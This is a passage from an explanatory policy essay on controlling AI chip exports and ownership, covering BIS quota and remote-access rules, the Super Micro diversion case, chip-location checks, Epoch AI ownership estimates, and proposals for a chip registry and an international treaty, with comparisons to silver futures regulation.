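Approved companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies faced no cap on their total AI computing power, but BIS limited where they could install it. They could put at most 25 percent of it outside those 19 countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

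An American company that owned the equivalent of 1 million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put no more than 70,000 in India. BIS counted the computing power of parents and subsidiaries together, so a company could not change its percentages by moving chips between them. But if it doubled its fleet at home, it could also put more chips in India. A position limit is meant to stop one owner from becoming too large, but these percentages did not limit an owner's total. The rule also did not restrict a cluster in Memphis, because building one there involved no export.

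### Objections, withdrawal and a second draft

The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* objected to giving every country the same allocation, under which India and Malta would each have received 50,000 H100s. Chip companies and several allied governments also protested. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, so nobody knows how the quotas would have worked.

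The Trump administration considered its own worldwide licensing system. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported in March 2026 that Commerce Department officials had drafted a rule requiring permission for virtually all exports of accelerators. Accounts of the leaked draft describe tiers based on the number of chips. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the lowest tier covered fewer than 1,000 GB300s or their equivalent and had lighter requirements. The market research firm TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reported that the highest tier began above 200,000 GB300s owned by one company in one country. At that tier, the host government would have had to take part in the approval, offer strict security commitments and make "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure.

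200,000 GB300s come to 12 billion TPP, the unit used in the Diffusion rule, which is more than twice the largest allowance that rule gave an approved company. Exceeding 200,000 would have led to negotiations between governments, so the threshold would have worked more like an accountability level than a position limit. The department withdrew the draft on March 13, about a week after the first report. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) quoted an official's comment that discussions had been preliminary, but no reason for the decision.

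### The Super Micro case

A quota or license works only if officials know who ends up with the chips. In the largest criminal case over diverted chips, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people associated with Super Micro, which helped build Colossus, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology. They allege that servers went to China. One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Another, the company's co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

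Prosecutors valued the servers at $2.5 billion, which would buy 50,000 H100s if each accelerator and its share of the server cost $50,000. The Diffusion rule would have allowed a whole country that many over three years. The number that reached China could be lower, since the charge covers what the defendants conspired to divert.

If the charges in the indictment are true, some people at the seller knew where the servers were going, but BIS had no application naming the Chinese buyer because the servers went to China without the required licenses. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, more than two years before the charges.

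It is harder to say what exposed the diversion. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) compares five prosecutions whose records describe companies that appeared legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and an inspection involving 2,107 servers. Inspections can produce evidence, but that does not mean one started the Super Micro investigation. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reported the arrest of a California company owner in another case. Such cases give only a minimum for the number of smuggled chips, because they exclude undetected shipments.

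A buyer who gets accelerators through an intermediary is hidden much like the customers behind the Swiss bank's silver account in 1979, whom even the broker could not name. But the bank still held the silver contracts, so regulators could keep asking who owned them. An intermediary that has resold its servers may have nothing left for regulators to freeze or inspect. A server maker that has been paid in full also loses no money if the real buyer turns out to be someone else, whereas a silver broker could.

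### Checking customers

BIS already considers who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, a company in Singapore with a Chinese parent has needed the same license as a company in China. BIS repeated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The rule is similar to aggregation in futures, except that the seller has to find out who the parent is.

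In November 2026, BIS went further with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Exporters and data centers must now check whether companies or people in China or other embargoed countries own or control a customer, directly or indirectly. The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS had earlier made customer checks a condition of selling certain less advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

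Sellers are the obvious choice to check buyers, because they negotiate with the buyer, arrange delivery and know how many chips an ordinary customer of that size would need. A license application also lets BIS review the sale before the chips leave. But a seller earns nothing from a sale it refuses, and a customer check cannot work if the person responsible for it wants the sale to go through. E.F. Hutton accepted a form from Bunker Hunt that listed no debts, and in the Super Micro case, prosecutors accuse people on the seller's own side.

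The five-country rule also burdens honest buyers. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that it could raise Thai data centers' costs and give American cloud companies an advantage over them. BIS presumably included the exemption because it can investigate an American company more easily. That seems right, though the Super Micro charges suggest that an American headquarters is a weak guarantee of compliance.

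### Verifying where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make it possible to check on chips after they are sold. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The department could choose among methods including data center inspections, statements from the companies that own the chips, and signals from the chips.

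One way to use such signals is to time them. A trusted server sends a coded question that only the right chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 100 kilometers × milliseconds until the reply.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 kilometers of the server and cannot be in mainland China. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where it should be. A reply after 30 milliseconds allows a distance of up to 3,000 kilometers, which includes southern China, but the network may have been slow, so a slow or missing reply is only a reason to investigate.

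The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The association has at least as strong a reason to say the technology doesn't work as Foster has to say it does, and the timing method needs little more than a chip that can prove its identity.

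The bill's flexibility is a bigger weakness, because the Commerce Department could choose to rely on company statements and would then again depend on the buyer's honesty. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone who says they have no legal experience, criticizes the option of "periodic" inspections because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. Nuclear inspectors use surprise visits for this reason.

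In July 2026 the Chip Security Act became one of three export-control bills that lawmakers moved to include in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The act's tracking requirement was then close to becoming law, but its details could still change because congressional leaders had not released the final text as of December 4.

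Location checks would track chips after a sale, which silver regulators never required for bullion. But the bill covers only exported chips, and a chip's location does not reveal who is using it.

### Renting chips remotely

A Chinese company that could not import accelerators could still rent them in a data center abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Amaranth used a similar loophole in natural gas.

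Megaspeed, a Singapore data center business under suspicion, may have sold Chinese customers remote access to AI technology, according to McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). House Democrats have asked for records of the government's investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

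The November 2026 rule requires a license to supply chips to a data center in any country if the supplier knows that the center will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after receiving its chips. Centers that already do so at this scale have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online stores use to suggest products.

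The threshold is low, since 760 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS can therefore see or refuse rentals long before they are large enough to train a leading model, but it will also have to deal with many customers who pose little danger. It plans to decide applications case by case.

Rented chips are easier to monitor than sold chips because the data center controls the machines and bills its customers regularly. Like a clearing broker, it has an up-to-date record of each large account. It can also cut a customer off, which a chip maker cannot do after a sale.

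The CFTC adds up positions by trader, but BIS adds up compute by data center. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to a single data center or to linked ones that share work as a unified whole. It can therefore miss a customer who rents moderate amounts of compute from several unconnected companies, none of which can see the others' records.

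Enforcement abroad is also uncertain. In the 1980s the CFTC could not make Naji Nahas answer a subpoena in Brazil, and BIS will have the same trouble with a foreign data center that refuses to hand over its records. BIS has more leverage than the CFTC had, because the data center will probably want more American chips. Under the rule, data centers that don't comply could face future export restrictions, and countries that tolerate evasion could face measures such as import restrictions.

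Critics have focused on how the government wrote the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which had never happened with a BIS rule, according to a Council on Foreign Relations fellow cited in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable." If renting out chips was legal before November 2026, the government would have to show that companies like Megaspeed did something else wrong.

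## Chip makers' sales records and proposals for an ownership registry

The CFTC can follow many futures traders because far fewer brokers report on them every day. AI chips also pass through relatively few companies on the way to their users. Nvidia designs most of them, server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build them into machines, and the largest cloud companies own the majority. Several researchers have proposed using these companies' records to create a registry of who owns the chips. Without one, outsiders have to estimate ownership from what the companies publish.

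### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives probably the most detailed public estimate of who owns AI chips. It covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, and measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The table uses that total to convert between chips and shares, so its figures are approximate.

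| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | 9.2 million | 46% |
| Chinese companies | 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave, a GPU rental company | 850,000 | 4% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

The five biggest American owners had 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024, as Epoch AI calculated.

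Most of these companies have never said how many chips they own. Epoch AI starts with the chip makers' revenue, works out how many chips it represents, and divides them among the buyers. For example, financial analysts attributed about 19 percent of Nvidia's 2024 revenue to Microsoft. Data center products brought in 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue was about 21 percent. The largest buyers also pay 5 to 10 percent less per chip than others, so they get 3 to 6 percent more chips than they would at the average price. Epoch AI compares the results with Nvidia's statements that big cloud companies provide about half of its data center revenue, and with Microsoft's and Meta's capital spending.

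It then repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the range that contains 90 percent of the results. CoreWeave's range is narrow, at 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents, because the company published its GPU count for 2024 and its power capacity throughout 2025. Google's own chips, called TPUs, account for almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents, and their range is 3.1 to 4.5 million. That 1.4 million difference is as large as the fleets of CoreWeave and xAI combined.

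Smuggling is a bigger problem for the Chinese figure. Epoch AI separately estimates that buyers in China obtained between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents illegally in 2024 and 2025. Moving those chips from "everyone else" to the Chinese row would raise China's share to between 6.5 and 13 percent.

The data also exclude Nvidia's unsold inventory and chips that Meta and Microsoft designed for themselves. *AI Chip Owners* explains that Epoch AI assigns ownership informally. Epoch AI credits xAI with clusters that outside investors partly own, and it does not track which country the chips are in.

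### A quarter of the chips and 15 percent of the silver

Google has 25 percent of the world's AI chips, a larger share than the Hunts had of the world's silver. At the end of 1979, the Hunts' whole position equaled about 15 percent of world silver stocks, and their bullion alone equaled 7 or 8 percent.

The Hunts had power over short sellers who owed silver. Google has no similar power, because nobody has promised to deliver chips that only Google can supply. Google also uses its chips or rents them to others, while the Hunts kept their bullion in vaults.

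What a company can train depends on how many chips it has, not on its share of the world's stock. A company with 1 percent of the stock would have 200,000 H100-equivalents, roughly twice the number needed to reach the 2023 executive order's cluster threshold at 16-bit precision. A trader with 1 percent of the world's silver would be much less of a concern. Shares of the chip stock also change quickly, since Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

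### What each company knows

Nvidia could not simply give a regulator a list of owners, because its direct customers are often server makers. Its annual report describes its revenue from indirect customers as "an estimation based upon multiple factors," such as purchase orders and product specifications. Companies based in Taiwan provided about 20 percent of its revenue in the latest financial year. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of those companies' data center purchases were for end customers in the United States and Europe.

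Suppose Nvidia sells 8,000 chips to a server maker in Taiwan, which builds them into 1,000 servers for a cloud company in Ohio. The cloud company rents all the servers to an AI developer and, three years later, sells them to a reseller. Nvidia knows the server maker and probably knows who the cloud company is. The server maker knows the cloud company, which knows the developer and the reseller. Only the reseller knows where the chips went after that.

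A registry would connect these records. According to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, fewer than two dozen factories can make advanced AI chips, and they already mark each chip with a unique number that is hard to remove. The registry would record each chip's number and owner, and note when the chip changed hands, broke or went out of use.

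### Proposals for a registry

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory of AI chip owners, mainly to support inspections. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine the snapshots on a random sample of a company's chips to check whether it had reported all its large training runs. A company could evade this check by training on chips the inspectors didn't know about, so the directory would track each chip from the factory. Owners would report resales and damaged chips, and inspectors would visit to confirm that a sample of the listed chips was there. People with consumer devices would be exempt.

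In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis evaluated a registry that the US government could run through BIS. Manufacturers would register high-end chips, and owners would report transfers. The group thought an executive order could create the registry, but that BIS lacked the money to enforce it without help from Congress. In June 2025 researchers made a narrower proposal, urging BIS to require notification of advanced chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025).

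Cloud companies could report on use as well as ownership. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they verify the identity of customers who rent compute on the scale needed for the most advanced models, record how much those customers use, and in some cases cut them off. The 2023 executive order directed American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. The paper proposes extending this to American customers.

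The strictest proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would make governments register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

| Proposal | Who reports | When | What it covers | How inspectors or officials check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-owner directory | factories and owners | manufacture, resale, damage | specialized AI chips | random physical inspections |
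| US registry | chip companies and owners | manufacture and transfer | high-end AI chips | mainly the threat of losing American supplies |
| Cloud records | cloud companies | while a customer rents | the largest AI customers | billing and usage data |
| Draft treaty | governments | every 90 days and before any transfer | clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | inspections, factory monitoring and intelligence |

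### Registering sixteen chips

The treaty's threshold of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is about one six-thousandth of the one in the 2023 executive order and has a different purpose. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so the threshold is low enough to make a banned training run impractical on unregistered chips.

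Each government would have 120 days to move its clusters into declared facilities and register the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. Any transfer, even within one country, would require 14 days' notice to an international technical body and that body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so owners could not secretly use chips they had reported as scrapped. The technical body would monitor new chips from the factory until installation, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

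According to the draft, data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 are probably not much harder. The researchers are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They still set the threshold well below 100 chips, hoping that sales records, whistleblowers and surprise inspections will expose small clusters that satellites cannot detect. These methods might catch a company with many employees and suppliers, but a government that wanted to hide a few hundred chips could silence witnesses and falsify its own register.

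### Chips that a registry could miss

Once a registry exists, a seller has a good reason to report each resale, because otherwise it remains responsible for chips that somebody else controls. But an owner might report a fake sale to hide chips it has kept, so the buyer would need to confirm the transfer. Convergence Analysis thought the United States would struggle to enforce this when the buyer and seller are both foreign companies. To do so, the United States would have to expand its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to certain goods made abroad, and threaten to cut off companies that did not report.

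Chips already sold would leave a larger gap in a registry. One that started in January 2026 and covered only new chips would have missed about 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for almost 200 clusters at the 2023 threshold. Old sales records could identify many of the first owners, but not everyone who later bought chips from them. The treaty's 120-day inventory would cover existing chips, but it would depend on each government to find them.

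Convergence Analysis argued that the US government could register new chips by dealing with only two or three companies, since Nvidia and AMD had over 95 percent of the market. That figure leaves out chips that companies design and keep. Google's TPUs make up about a fifth of the world's stock, and Google had sold none of them by the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that Google leads all other owners because of them. A rule based on manufacture would cover these chips, which a rule based on sales would miss.

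Google's AI chips, called TPUs, are also starting to reach other owners. Broadcom, which helps design and supply them, had $21 billion in TPU orders from Anthropic by early 2026. It aimed to deliver 1 gigawatt of TPUs that year, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip, that delivery would give Anthropic the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, more than CoreWeave's entire fleet.

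An American registry could not make Huawei report its customers in China, where it has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. A chip maker can also report the wrong buyer without meaning to. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, so TSMC's records would have named those companies instead of Huawei. The treaty would place Chinese factories under international monitoring, but only if Beijing agreed to it.

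### Owners and users

Even a perfect registry of chip owners would give a misleading picture of AI development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
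| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

OpenAI probably used the most compute, but it owned very few chips and would hardly have appeared in an ownership registry. Its compute came mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so someone would have to add up those companies' reports to find OpenAI's total, as CFTC staff do for a trader with several brokers.

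*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a legal threshold. That would work much like a reportable level in futures trading.

The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among its AI lab, other products and cloud customers. A rule for cloud customers might miss Google's internal use. Heim and colleagues would prevent that by applying the same rules to companies that supply their own AI labs. But Google would then be reporting on itself, and its reports would lack the independence that makes a broker's report useful.

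Reports on foreign customers also depend on who runs the data center. BIS asks for lists of certain remote customers before it licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* argues that BIS has "almost zero leverage" once the chips arrive, because Chinese companies would have to enforce the conditions. That may overstate the problem, since BIS could still refuse future sales.

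### Better chips and better algorithms

A registry that counts H100-equivalents can keep up with faster chips, but it will cover clusters with fewer and fewer chips. By the performance measure BIS uses for export controls, a GB300 is worth nearly four H100s, so five of them exceed the treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Many more laboratories and small businesses might own five chips than 16.

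More efficient algorithms are harder to deal with because they let a developer achieve more with the same registered chips. The draft treaty would let its technical body lower the threshold, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, which is far more intrusive than keeping a list of chips.

New algorithms can also reduce the need to have all the chips in one place. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small by current standards. If the method works for larger ones, a developer could spread its training over many clusters that are each too small to require registration. A registry that counted all of an owner's chips together would be harder to evade this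 way.

### How ready are the checks?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips, from ones governments could use now to ones that exist only as ideas. These five matter most for a registry.

| Check | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | usable now | each company sees only its own customers |
| Physical inspections | usable now | slow, and not continuous |
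| Checks on customers' identities | near-term | a customer can divide its rentals among several companies |
| Chip registry | near-term | secure chip identifiers need more research |
| Counting operations on the chip itself | needs research | no working prototype |

The records and inspections that a basic registry needs are therefore mostly available. How much work the inspectors have depends on how few missing chips they want to be able to detect. If they check a random selection of an owner's registered chips,

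chance of finding nothing wrong = (1 − share of chips checked)^(number of chips missing).

If an owner registered 100,000 H100s but secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors who checked 300 chips would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner had moved only 17, just enough to exceed the treaty's threshold, inspectors would have to check about 16,000 chips for the same chance. These checks would not reveal chips that were never registered.

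Finding a chip also does not show what it has been doing. In one test, software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but researchers have not systematically tested such software against customers who try to disguise their work. H100s already count some of their operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and an owner may be able to tamper with them.

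Secure counters could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, chip manufacturing may be less concentrated, which would make it harder to require the counters in every new chip. A registry also becomes harder to run as the number of manufacturers grows, but it could start with chips' existing serial numbers.

### Cost, secrecy and state power

Registering new chips would be cheap because few companies make them. Tracking every resale would cost more, and the treaty would cost more still. Some owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored data center and use them remotely. The treaty's researchers do not think this is too much to ask, since many companies already rent chips that way. But it could be a serious burden for a hospital or defense contractor that keeps its computers on site to protect its data.

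The need for secrecy is a stronger objection. Sales records can reveal a company's plans to its competitors, and a list of every cluster's location would be valuable to spies and saboteurs. The treaty's researchers acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information. They see one benefit in gathering chips at known sites, because other countries could more easily disable them if a government broke the agreement, but that vulnerability might also discourage governments from signing.

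For cloud customers, Heim and colleagues reply that a provider can usually work out whether a customer is training a model, and how much compute it is using, without looking at its code or data. That is enough if regulators want to know only those two things, but to check what data a model was trained on, the provider would currently need direct access to the customer's files. Heim and colleagues also recognize that foreign governments and companies might avoid American cloud providers that report on them.

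The most serious worry is what governments could do with the information. Convergence Analysis notes that a registry would not restrict anyone by itself, but would make it easier to limit how much compute an organization may have. It also expects America's allies to object if Washington monitors sales between foreign companies. Some designs would also let governments disable chips remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many countries will reject this, and nobody has worked out in detail how several governments could share that power.

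The draft treaty would give the United States and China the only two initial seats on its executive council. The researchers who drafted it admit that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the current race to build superintelligence creates more. That argument will persuade only people who share their view of the danger. The draft presumes that members may buy and sell chips, but a country such as France or India would need the technical body's approval to move chips between its own cities, and either the United States or China could veto the decision.
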